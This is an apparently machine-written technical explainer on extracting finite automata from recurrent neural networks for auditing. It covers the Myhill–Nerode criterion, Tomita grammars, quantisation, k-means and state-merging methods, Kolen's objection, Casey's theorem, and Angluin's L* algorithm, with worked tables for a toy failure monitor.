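# Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks for audit: state counts, fidelity and the cost of exactness

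## In what sense is a recurrent network a finite automaton?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers called its hidden vector, which is its only record of what it has read so far. Engineers train such networks to classify sequences, for instance to check whether an email address is well formed or to predict whether a running process will fail. Their classifications are often accurate, but the rule behind them is hard to recover because nobody can work it out by looking at a vector of fifty or five hundred numbers.

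A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) does a similar job but is much simpler. It has a finite list of states, moves from one to another as each symbol arrives, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to the state it ends in. The whole automaton fits in a table, which a person can read if it is short and a program can search exhaustively even if it is long. Automaton extraction means trying to obtain, from a trained network, a DFA that gives the same verdicts or nearly the same.

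Much of the interest for auditing comes from monitors, which are models that read a running process step by step and raise an alert when they expect or detect trouble. Anyone who lets a monitor interrupt work will want to know what triggers its alerts. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. After each step, the monitor uses the prefix (the run so far) to estimate the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. It raises an alert when the estimate first reaches a threshold.

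### Two machines that read one symbol at a time

Formally, a DFA has five parts:

- a finite alphabet Σ of symbols
- a finite set Q of states
- a start state q₀
- a transition function δ, which assigns exactly one next state to every pair of a state and a symbol
- a set F of accepting states, which is a subset of Q

The DFA starts in q₀. For each symbol in the sequence, it moves to the state that δ gives for the current state and that symbol. It accepts the sequence if the last state is in F and rejects it otherwise.

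For example, a toy monitor has an alphabet of two symbols, 0 for a failed step and 1 for a successful one. It should reject any run that contains three failures in a row (000), where rejecting means raising the alert. Four states are enough, and the start state is Clear.

| State | What has happened | On 0, go to | On 1, go to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | no failure since the last success or the start | One | Clear | accept |
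| One | exactly one failure since then | Two | Clear | accept |
| Two | exactly two failures since then | Alarm | Clear | accept |
| Alarm | 000 has occurred at some point | Alarm | Alarm | reject |

On the run 10010001, the monitor starts in Clear and stays there on the first success (1). Two failures (00) take it through One to Two, and the next success takes it back to Clear. Three more failures take it through One and Two to Alarm. Both arrows out of Alarm return to Alarm, so the monitor stays there on the final success and the DFA rejects the run.

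A recurrent classifier has two functions in place of the table. The update function g computes the new hidden vector from the old one and the current symbol, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), starting from a fixed vector h₀. The readout f maps a hidden vector to accept or reject, or to a score. In the Elman network, the oldest common design, g multiplies the symbol's vector and the old hidden vector by two trained matrices, adds a constant vector, and applies the tanh function to every entry, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) have more elaborate update functions, with gates that control how much of the old vector is kept. The difference hardly matters here, because both still consist of a start vector, an update and a readout.

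### An automaton with too many states

The start vector h₀ corresponds to q₀, the update g to δ, and the readout f to F. The two definitions differ only in that the network's set of states need not be finite, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe a recurrent classifier as "a deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine".

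We can draw this machine as a tree in which each prefix has its own node, with arrows to the prefixes that extend it by one symbol. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) use this procedure in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* to track how networks learn. If two prefixes produce the same hidden vector, they share a node. Any continuation then gives the same outputs after either prefix, because g and f depend on the prefix only through the hidden vector. If enough prefixes coincide, every arrow eventually leads back to an existing node, and the tree becomes a finite automaton.

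Usually they do not coincide. With two symbols there are more than a million prefixes of length 20, and each may have a hidden vector of its own. (Strictly, a computer stores each number in finitely many bits, so the vectors must run out at some point. For fifty numbers of 32 bits each, that point could be as far off as 2¹⁶⁰⁰ vectors, which is no help to an auditor.)

But a network can have infinitely many hidden vectors and still behave simply. For example, a network for the three-failures rule could keep two numbers. The first counts the current failures and stays at 3 once it gets there. The second, e, starts at ½ and becomes (e + x)/2 after each symbol x. The readout depends only on the first number, so the network gives exactly the same verdicts as the four-state table. But e is different for every prefix, so no two prefixes share a hidden vector, and merging prefixes with identical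 vectors leaves the tree infinite. Requiring identical vectors is therefore too strict a test of whether two prefixes belong to the same state.

### When two prefixes belong to the same state

Two prefixes u and v should be grouped together if, for every sequence w, including the empty one, u followed by w gets the same verdict as v followed by w. This is the Myhill–Nerode criterion, named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who proved in the 1950s that the number of groups equals the number of states in the smallest DFA that gives the same verdicts.

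If some continuation w separates u from v, a correct DFA cannot be in the same state after both, because it would then give uw and vw the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. So a correct DFA needs at least one state per group. It needs no more than that, because the groups can serve as states. If u and v are in the same group, then so are ua and va for any symbol a, since a continuation w that separated ua from va would give a continuation aw that separated u from v. Each symbol therefore leads from each group to exactly one group, which defines the transition function. The resulting DFA is the minimal automaton for the given set of accepted sequences, and it is unique up to the names of its states.

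For the toy monitor, three continuations do all the separating.

| Prefix (state) | then nothing | then 0 | then 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Clear) | accept | accept | accept |
| 10 (One) | accept | accept | reject |
| 100 (Two) | accept | reject | reject |
| 1000 (Alarm) | reject | reject | reject |

No two rows agree, so any DFA for this rule has at least four states. The table above has exactly four, so it is minimal. The strings 1, 11 and 0101 all belong to Clear, even if a network stores them differently.

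Since the criterion mentions only verdicts, it applies to a network as well as to a table. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tino, Horne and colleagues start from a network with uncountably many possible hidden vectors and group together those that no input can distinguish. They show that if the network exactly mimics a finite machine without redundant states, the groups it can reach form that same machine with its states renamed. A recurrent classifier is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton when its verdicts sort all prefixes into finitely many such groups. If there are infinitely many groups, as for a network that matches parentheses nested to any depth, no DFA is equivalent to it.

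Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. They then tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, and it accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others. A cluster analysis grouped its hidden vectors by the node of the grammar that the string had reached, much as a DFA sorts strings by state. Within each cluster, however, the vectors formed subgroups according to the path taken to that node, which a DFA does not record. Networks with more hidden units than the task needed could perform just as well without forming clusters that matched the nodes. A method that looks for states among the hidden vectors therefore cannot assume that a network that classifies strings correctly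 has a matching cluster for each state.

Van Rossem and Saxe observed a recurrent network becoming a finite automaton during training. Its task was parity, where the network must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and for which two states suffice. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on every sequence up to length 10 and drew its automaton at each stage of training. The automaton first grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data. Its nodes then merged until it was finite, at which point the network became correct on sequences far longer than any it had seen (they tested lengths up to 10,000). All 103,460 pairs of prefixes whose vectors merged agreed on every possible future output. In their theory, gradient descent can merge only pairs that agree on all continuations in the training data, which is close to the Myhill–Nerode criterion. They also predict that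 short prefixes may stay separate even when they could merge, so the network can end up with a finite automaton that is larger than the minimal one.

### The seven Tomita grammars

The three-failures rule is number 4 of seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, call them the languages "classically used to evaluate DFA extraction from RNNs". The state counts here include any dead state, such as Alarm, from which no sequence recovers.

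| No. | Accepted sequences | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd block of 1s with an odd block of 0s somewhere after it | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be missing | 5 |

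Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that the main advantage of the Tomita grammars is that the true DFA is known, so a researcher can compare an extracted DFA with it. With real data there may be no true DFA to compare against. Wang and colleagues also value how widely the grammars differ in the number of sequences they accept. Of the 1,024 sequences of length 10, grammar 1 accepts one and grammar 4 accepts 504. The grammars are still in use, for example in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). They are also very easy, since they have two symbols and at most five states. Success on them is a minimum requirement for an extraction method, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on monitors of real processes.

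### What an auditor wants from the summary

Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines the goal as a model that mimics the network "to a satisfactory degree" while being more transparent. An auditor would probably want the automaton to be small enough to read, faithful and checkable. A faithful automaton agrees with the network even where the network departs from the rule it was supposed to learn. A checkable one lets a program settle a question about all possible runs at once. In the toy monitor, for instance, the two arrows out of Alarm are enough to establish that no later success cancels an alert, however long the run.

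These demands can conflict, especially where the network is flawed. Suppose a network has learned the three-failures rule but overlooks three failures that come directly after 40 or more successes in a row. A faithful DFA now has to count successes. The continuation 000 separates a run of 40 successes from a run of 39, since the network accepts the first and rejects the second. Similar continuations separate every pair among the 41 prefixes that consist of 0 to 40 successes, so by the Myhill–Nerode criterion the automaton needs at least 41 states. The four-state table would agree with this network on nearly every short run but would leave out the defect, which is what the auditor most needed to see. A program could easily check the larger automaton, but a person might well miss the defect in it. Even a rigorous check of the four-state table would prove something about the table that is false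 of the network.

### From clusters to agent monitors

The clusters that Cleeremans and colleagues saw in 1989 suggested that one might read an automaton off a network, and in the early 1990s Lee Giles and others began to do so by treating groups of similar hidden vectors as states. In 1996 Christian Omlin and Giles published the best-known version, which cuts the range of each hidden number into equal intervals, and demonstrated it on networks with 8 hidden numbers. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, recount that Mike Casey proved in the same year that a network which robustly learns a language some DFA can recognise must organise its hidden vectors to correspond to that DFA. In a 2018 conference paper, Weiss and colleagues instead queried the network and built the automaton from its outputs, which made GRUs and LSTMs with hundreds of hidden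 numbers manageable. Clustering is still in use, and Ginn and colleagues use it to build machines that inflect words in real languages. Huang and colleagues (2026) applied automata to monitoring AI agents. They pair a GRU that issues the warnings with DFAs that average between 5 and 32 states, each state labelled with a risk of failure instead of a plain accept or reject. A merging procedure builds each DFA from the event symbols that the GRU reads and the recorded outcomes of past runs, not from the GRU's hidden vectors, so they have to measure how closely the DFA follows the GRU.

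## How can an automaton be read off the hidden vectors?

The oldest extraction methods assume that, in a trained network, hidden vectors for the same state lie close together. If they do, one can partition the space of hidden vectors into regions, treat each region as a state, and record where each symbol leads from each region. The methods differ mainly in how they partition the space, and a bad partition can produce a poor automaton even when the network's behavior is simple.

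### Cutting the space into boxes

Weiss and colleagues present the procedure that Omlin and Giles published in 1996 in a form that works with any partition into finitely many regions:

1. Make the region that contains the start vector h₀ the start state, with h₀ as its sample.
2. Apply the readout to the sample. Its verdict becomes the verdict of the whole region.
3. Apply the update function to the sample once for each symbol, and draw an arrow to the region where each new vector lands.
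4. If that region is new, keep the vector as its sample and repeat steps 2 and 3 there. If the region already has a sample, discard the vector.
5. Stop when every region found so far has its arrows.

The procedure must end because there are finitely many regions. It always produces a DFA because each region has a single sample, with one accept-or-reject label and one successor per symbol. It would produce a DFA even from a network that matches parentheses to any depth, so producing one is no evidence that the network behaves like a DFA. A standard minimisation algorithm then usually merges states that accept exactly the same continuations.

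Omlin and Giles drew the partition by quantisation, dividing the range of each hidden number into q equal intervals. This can go wrong, as it does with the two-number network for the three-failures rule. That network stores a count of failures (0 to 3) and a number e that moves halfway towards each new symbol. With q = 2, quantisation splits the count at 1.5 and e at ½, with exactly ½ grouped with the high values.

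| Region | Sample (count, e) | Verdict | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low count, high e (start) | (0, ½) | accept | (1, ¼): low count, low e | (0, ¾): same region |
| low count, low e | (1, ¼) | accept | (2, ⅛): high count, low e | (0, ⅝): start region |
| high count, low e | (2, ⅛) | accept | (3, 1/16): same region | (0, 9/16): start region |

The network rejects the vector (3, 1/16), which it reaches after a third failure. The procedure discards this vector because it falls in a region whose sample had a count of only 2. All three states of the automaton accept, so it never raises an alert. With q = 4, each count has its own interval. The procedure then reaches 8 of the 16 regions, and minimisation reduces them to the correct four states.

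Finer intervals are therefore safer, but splitting each of d hidden numbers into q intervals gives qᵈ regions. With q = 2, Omlin and Giles's 8 hidden numbers give 256 regions, 50 give about 10¹⁵, and 500 give about 10¹⁵⁰. The procedure only has to handle the regions it reaches, but those can still be far too many, and the grid cannot be made coarser because q must be at least 2.

### Clustering the vectors

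Clustering draws regions only where there are vectors. The user runs the network on many sequences and records the hidden vector after every symbol. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres among these vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until little changes. The user must choose k, but the number of regions stays at k regardless of how many numbers each hidden vector contains.

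For each cluster and symbol, Wang and colleagues (2017) counted where the recorded vectors went next and drew the transition to the most frequent destination, instead of relying on one sample. If k, the number of clusters, is too small, two states can end up in one cluster, and the same symbol then seems to lead to two different places although the network is deterministic. If k is too large, a state only splits into several clusters, which minimisation can merge.

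They trained ten networks on each Tomita grammar and extracted an automaton for every k from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per grammar. The share of automata that classified the whole test set correctly ranged from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1, and averaged 75%. Most failures occurred when k was below 8. The automata for grammars 3, 4 and 7 had one or two more states than the true ones because the training strings all had at least three symbols and the automata reflected that restriction. An auditor would want to see this effect of the training data.

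Ginn and colleagues repair contradictory clusters by splitting them. When a symbol leads from one cluster to several destinations, each more often than a set threshold, they train a small classifier to separate the cluster's vectors by destination and split it accordingly. This can produce large machines, such as their 280-state machine for Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. An expert built one by hand with 30 states. Both inflected 86.5% of the test words correctly.

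### Boxes and clusters on 180 networks

Weiss and colleagues tested both kinds of partition on the same networks. They generated 30 random minimal DFAs: ten with 5 states and 3 symbols, ten with 5 states and 5 symbols, and ten with 10 states and 3 symbols. For each DFA they trained six two-layer networks, a GRU and an LSTM at each of three sizes, with hidden vectors of 50, 100 or 500 numbers. They trained on 5,000 sequences of up to 100 symbols, and the network had to give the right verdict after every symbol. Most of the 180 networks learned their language perfectly. The main exceptions were the smallest networks on the ten-state languages, where LSTMs averaged 91% accuracy and GRUs 94%.

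For quantisation, they used q = 2 and stopped after 500 seconds. Many of the automata still lacked transitions, so they measured coverage, the share of test sequences that the automaton could read to the end, separately from agreement with the network on those sequences. For k-means, they clustered the vectors of 5,000 prefixes with seven values of k from 1 to 31 and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on its test set. The table gives averages over ten networks for the three-symbol languages.

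| Network, hidden numbers | States in the true DFA | Quantisation: states | Coverage at length 10 / 100 / 1,000 | k-means: states | k-means: agreement at length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 50 | 5 | 21,359 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 5.0 | 100% |
| GRU, 500 | 5 | 82,933 | 100% / 13% / 0% | 5.0 | 100% |
| GRU, 50 | 10 | 100,417 | 100% / 27% / 14% | 12.4 | 84% |
| GRU, 500 | 10 | 82,378 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 10.0 | 99% |
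| LSTM, 50 | 5 | 16,868 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 4.5 | 85% |
| LSTM, 500 | 5 | 60,295 | 100% / 42% / 21% | 5.0 | 86% |
| LSTM, 50 | 10 | 77,538 | 100% / 44% / 31% | 6.4 | 65% |
| LSTM, 500 | 10 | 64,720 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 11.6 | 89% |

When the quantised automata gave an answer, it matched the network's at least 94% of the time, and usually every time. But they needed between about 17,000 and 103,000 states for languages that require five or ten. With five symbols and 500 hidden numbers, they covered only 2 or 3% of sequences even at length 10. The high agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes the sequences the automata could not process. As Weiss and colleagues point out, there are so many boxes that each vector the procedure encountered may have had its own. An automaton built that way would have memorised the prefixes explored.

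The k-means automata averaged between 3 and 12 states. They agreed almost perfectly with most of the GRUs, but their agreement with the LSTMs ranged from 65% to 98%. For the smaller LSTMs on five-state languages with five symbols, k-means reached 80 to 83%, only 6 to 9 points above the 74% reached by automata with about two states in another of the team's experiments. Query learning, which uses the network's classifications of sequences, found five-state automata that matched many of the LSTMs, so those networks were not too complicated for a small automaton. Weiss and colleagues leave open why k-means does so much worse on LSTMs. It failed completely on an LSTM trained to recognise email addresses, where the automaton rejected every sequence even though they tried values of k up to 100.

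### Which languages are hard

An earlier comparison also found that both the type of network and the language mattered. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied k-means to five types of network on all seven Tomita grammars. They gave the networks for each grammar roughly equal numbers of parameters, trained them all to 100% accuracy on the training set, and ran 130 extractions for each combination.

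One measure of a grammar's difficulty is the average number of symbols one must change to turn an accepted string into a rejected one, or the reverse. For strings of length 14, the figure is 4.00 for grammar 1, 1.22 for grammar 4 and 1.00 for grammars 5 and 6. A low figure means that accepted and rejected strings look alike. In grammar 5, changing any symbol of an accepted string makes it unacceptable, so the network cannot ignore any of them.

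On grammars 5 and 6, only second-order networks and multiplicative integration networks ever yielded the correct automaton. Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs all failed. A second-order network in effect has a separate matrix for each input symbol, much as a DFA has a separate column of transitions for each symbol, and a multiplicative integration network approximates a second-order one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates of GRUs and LSTMs may distinguish states even when their vectors are not separated in space, in which case a distance-based method would miss the difference.

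On grammar 2, one of the easier grammars, automata extracted from Elman networks had close to 100% accuracy, but only about 10% were exactly right. Grammar 2 accepts at most one string of any length, so an automaton can implement the wrong rule and still classify nearly every string correctly.

### Merging the nodes of a tree

Instead of dividing up the space in advance, one can start from the tree of prefixes and merge nodes that seem to belong together. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, do this in three steps:

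1. Run the network on a sample of strings, build the tree of their prefixes, and store the network's verdict and hidden vector at each node.
2. Merge two nodes if they have the same verdict and the cosine of the angle between their vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number. The merged node takes over the arrows of both but keeps the vector of only one.
3. Minimise the result.

The original tree recognises only strings in the sample. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton read strings of any length. (It can also leave a node with two arrows for the same symbol, but a standard construction turns such a machine into a DFA.)

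Their choice of κ = 0.01 has a geometric reason. In an Elman network with large weights, the tanh function pushes every hidden number close to −1 or 1. Two vectors of 100 such numbers that differ in one place have a cosine of 98/100, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps them apart while leaving some room for numbers that are not quite at −1 or 1. With κ = 0.5, the method merged far too much and reduced grammar 2 to an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold left many redundant states, but minimisation then removed them, so, as with k, starting with too many states is safer than starting with too few.

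They tested the method on Elman networks with 100 hidden units, trained well past perfect accuracy. From 300 strings of length 10, the method recovered the exact automaton for grammars 1 to 6 every time. For grammar 7, it did so in three of five attempts, with an average agreement of 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters did equally well on the first six grammars but reached only 57% agreement on the seventh, where it produced a single state.

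K-means succeeded on grammars 5 and 6, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues could not extract either from an Elman network. The difference in training probably explains this. Merrill and Tsilivis used 100,000 strings of 100 symbols and supplied the correct verdict after every symbol, whereas Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 12 symbols for these two grammars and supplied the verdict only at the end. Training with a verdict after every symbol pushes a network harder to keep its states apart, which may also be why k-means did well on the GRUs of Weiss and colleagues.

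The merging test compares only the verdicts and vectors of the two nodes. It doesn't check any continuations, whereas the Myhill–Nerode criterion requires agreement on all of them. Like clustering, the method assumes that two vectors that are close together now will later produce the same verdicts.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that this assumption can fail. He built a network with three hidden numbers that outputs A or B according to the sign of the first, and ran it from a thousand start vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, the vectors first gave different outputs. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole area that the network uses. If the ball counts as one state, that state has no single correct output seven steps later. Smaller regions only postpone the problem, because the distance between neighbouring vectors grows exponentially.

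Wang and colleagues responded to this objection in their 2017 study by using random start vectors for the ten networks they trained on each grammar. With enough clusters, the start vector made little difference to the extracted automaton. This is good evidence that extraction is repeatable across well-trained networks, but it does not test Kolen's point, which was that neighbouring vectors inside one network may drift apart.

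Kolen also objected that the result depends on how the observer divides the space. He imagines a point moving around a circle at constant speed while an observer records at regular intervals whether it is to the right (r) or the left (l) of a line. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, whose lengths differ by at most one. Across points of all speeds the runs can have any length, so a machine that recognises these records must count without limit, which no DFA can do. If the observer divides the circle into three parts, three successive runs have to match, which takes a still more powerful kind of machine, even though the points move exactly as before. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes such a system equivalent to a finite automaton.

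The objection clearly applies to quantisation. In the two-number network above, q = 2 gave an automaton that never raises an alert and q = 4 gave the correct one. But the observer of a recurrent classifier has less freedom than Kolen's observer, because the readout already separates accepted vectors from rejected ones. The Myhill–Nerode criterion then determines how to divide each of these two sets into states, independently of the observer.

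Blair and Pollack (1995) apply the same idea in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*. Their procedure begins with two regions, accept and reject. Whenever a symbol leads from one region into several, the procedure splits that region by where its vectors go, and it repeats this until no such region is left. They prove that if the splitting ends, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly.

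Blair and Pollack applied it to a network with two hidden numbers that had learned the three-failures rule. The accepted vectors first split into those from which one more failure would lead to rejection (the state Two) and the rest. The rest then split into One and Clear, which with Alarm made four states. Defining these regions did not require choosing q, k or κ, but to compute them Blair and Pollack had to approximate the space by a grid of points, which is practical for two hidden numbers but not for fifty.

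### Casey's theorem and its limits

The splitting ends only if the network has suitable regions. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network has such regions, one for each state of the minimal automaton, if it carries out a DFA's computation robustly. Robustness here roughly means that small disturbances of the hidden vector do not change the verdicts.

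*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) gives conditions for a network to behave as a DFA. Each DFA state must have its own region of hidden vectors. The regions can't overlap, and each must have a non-empty interior, meaning that it contains at least a small ball. From any vector in a state's region, the network must give the same outputs as the DFA would from that state. The network must also start in the start state's region. If the DFA moves from state i to state j on symbol a, that symbol must take the network from every vector in region Xᵢ to a vector in region Xⱼ, written g(Xᵢ, a) ⊆ Xⱼ.

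This answers Kolen for robust networks. Neighbouring vectors may move apart, but they cannot end up in the regions of different states as long as the network reads the same symbols from each. Because the regions have some thickness, a fine enough grid can separate them. Blair and Pollack report Casey's result that the grid method of Giles and colleagues will then find the automaton.

The theorem does not establish whether a particular trained network is robust. Blair and Pollack trained a network with a two-number hidden vector on each of Tomita's original small sets of examples until it classified them all correctly. They then extracted automata using two grids. If a network is equivalent to a DFA, the number of states should settle as the grid becomes finer.

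| Tomita grammar | States in the minimal automaton | States found, 200 × 200 grid | States found, 500 × 500 grid | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | not needed |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 | did not settle |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 | did not settle |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | not needed |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 | did not settle |

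This test suggests that five of the seven networks had learned their examples without becoming equivalent to any DFA. With more training, two of them appeared to become equivalent to one, but the other three still had not after 10,000 passes through the data. The few examples could be fit in many ways, and a rule that no DFA can express was apparently easier for these networks to learn.

The theorem also does not specify how fine the grid has to be. The network for grammar 5 gave 21 states on the coarser grid and 7 on the finer one, so a single extraction would have been misleading. Trying a finer grid is easy with two hidden numbers, but with fifty even the coarsest grid is impractical. K-means avoids the grid, but each of its regions is the area nearest to one centre, and the theorem does not require a state's region to have that shape. The theorem also does not guarantee that the automaton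 is the intended one, because a network that robustly computes a flawed rule has regions for that rule's states.

Maass and Orponen show in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce networks of this kind to the computational power of finite automata. But a monitor on an ordinary computer produces the same vector every time it reads the same prefix, so its verdicts can depend on differences that noise would wipe out.

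High accuracy does not show whether a network meets Casey's condition. After 371 passes through the training data, Blair and Pollack's network for the three-failures rule classified every example correctly, and their finer grid gave up to 2,564 states. After one more pass, which moved the weights by a total distance of 0.004, the same analysis gave four states.

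## How can an automaton be learned by questioning the network?

Quantisation and clustering both require someone to choose how finely to divide the hidden vectors, and a poor choice can ruin the automaton. The Myhill–Nerode criterion depends only on verdicts, so the states might instead be found from the network's verdicts. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), works this way. L* learns an unknown set of sequences from a "teacher", which can be anything that answers two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether a particular sequence belongs to the set. The second, an equivalence query, is whether a proposed automaton, the hypothesis, accepts exactly the sequences in the set. If it does not, the teacher must supply a counterexample. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues used a trained recurrent network as the teacher.

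### The table of prefixes and suffixes

L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and the cell records whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix is accepted after one and rejected after the other. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state until a new column separates them.

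The upper part of the table holds the prefixes that stand for states. The lower part holds all their extensions by one symbol, except those that are already in the upper part. L* needs the extensions to work out where the arrows go. Before it can read an automaton off the table, two conditions must hold:

- **Closed:** every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise, some arrow would lead to a state that does not exist yet. L* repairs this by moving the prefix with the new row to the upper part.
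- **Consistent:** if two upper prefixes have the same row, adding the same symbol to both gives equal rows again. Otherwise, one state would have two different successors for that symbol. L* repairs this by adding a column. Its suffix is the symbol followed by a suffix on which the extended rows differ.

Each distinct row in the upper part then becomes a state, and the row of the empty prefix is the start state. A state accepts if its cell under the empty suffix is "accept". Reading symbol a takes the automaton from the state of prefix u to the state of prefix ua.

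### Learning the three-failures rule

Suppose the teacher answers queries using the rule of the toy monitor, which rejects any run that contains 000. L* begins with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The teacher accepts the empty sequence, 0 and 1, so all three rows are the same and the table is closed and consistent. The first hypothesis therefore has a single state that accepts everything, so as a monitor it would never raise an alert.

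The teacher rejects this hypothesis and returns a counterexample, say 000. L* adds 000 and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table. The table is still closed but no longer consistent. The prefixes 0 and 00 have the same row, but appending 0 to them gives 00, which the teacher accepts, and 000, which it rejects. L* therefore adds the column 0. Now 00 has its own row, but the empty prefix and 0 still share one. Appending 0 to them gives 0 and 00, whose rows differ in the new column, so L* adds the column 00, which gives the final table.

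| Prefix | Part | then nothing | then 0 | then 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | accept | accept | accept | Clear |
| 0 | upper | accept | accept | reject | One |
| 00 | upper | accept | reject | reject | Two |
| 000 | upper | reject | reject | reject | Alarm |
| 1 | lower | accept | accept | accept | Clear |
| 01 | lower | accept | accept | accept | Clear |
| 001 | lower | accept | accept | accept | Clear |
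| 0000 | lower | reject | reject | reject | Alarm |
| 0001 | lower | reject | reject | reject | Alarm |

The second hypothesis is the correct four-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it. L* needed two equivalence queries and the verdicts on 19 different sequences. The three columns of its table are the three continuations that separated the four states under the Myhill–Nerode criterion.

This table was closed throughout, but the first table for Tomita's grammar 5 is not. That grammar accepts sequences with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The teacher accepts the empty sequence but rejects 0, so the row of 0 is missing from the upper part of the table and L* has to move 0 there.

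### When L* stops and when it is right

Angluin proved that the hypothesis is the smallest automaton that agrees with the table. Any automaton that agrees with the table but accepts a different set of sequences has more states. After a counterexample, the new hypothesis still agrees with the old table but differs from the old hypothesis on the counterexample, so it must have more states. If the minimal automaton has n states, the hypothesis can never have more than n, because two prefixes in the same Myhill–Nerode group always have the same row. L* therefore makes at most n equivalence queries.

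In November 2026, a computer check of this argument appeared. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, wrote L* as a working program in Lean, a language in which programs and machine-checked proofs about them can share one file. Their theorems concern the program itself, so a bug that broke a proven property would also break the proof. They separate two requirements that the usual description of a teacher combines:

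- If some DFA accepts exactly the teacher's set and every counterexample is genuine, L* stops. Its result never has more states than the minimal automaton.
- If the teacher also confirms only correct hypotheses, the result is the minimal automaton.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig ran the program on grammar 5 with a teacher that tests each hypothesis on 500 random sequences of ten symbols. The teacher found two counterexamples, and the final automaton had four states. The correctness theorem does not cover such a teacher, because random tests can miss a counterexample. The researchers could confirm the result only because they already knew a four-state automaton for the language.

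The proof implies that if a DFA equivalent to the network exists but L* stops too early, at a wrong hypothesis, that hypothesis has fewer states than the network's minimal automaton. It may accept strings that the network rejects, or reject strings that the network accepts, but it cannot contain a superfluous state. Weiss and colleagues make the same point about their extraction method, in which concrete inputs to the network justify every separate state. Partitioning the hidden vectors, by contrast, can produce states that correspond to nothing in the network's classifications.

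### A network as the teacher

Membership queries are easy to answer with a recurrent classifier, because one only has to run the network on the sequence and read the verdict, without looking at hidden vectors. If the network gives a score instead, the user has to choose a threshold. Weiss and colleagues do this for networks that predict the next symbol, counting a sequence as accepted if the network assigned a probability of at least t to every symbol in it and to its ending there. Changing t changes the set of accepted sequences, so the extracted automaton describes the network and the threshold together. The same would be true of an automaton extracted from a monitor that raises an alert when its estimated risk reaches a threshold.

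Equivalence queries are harder to answer, because there are infinitely many sequences and a network has no list of states to compare with those of the hypothesis. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2026) points out that the problem is undecidable in general, which means that no program can give the right answer for every network. Anyone who uses L* on a network therefore needs a substitute for the equivalence query, and the quality of the automaton depends on that substitute.

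### Random testing

The simplest substitute is to test random sequences. The algorithm that Mayr and Yovine (2018) propose in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* accepts a hypothesis that agrees with the network on every sequence in a random sample. The algorithm treats the network as a black box, so it works for any network that classifies sequences. If the sample is large enough, the automaton is probably approximately correct, which means that disagreements with the network are probably rare among sequences drawn in the same way as the sample. Angluin had already compared equivalence queries with this standard in *Queries and Concept Learning*.

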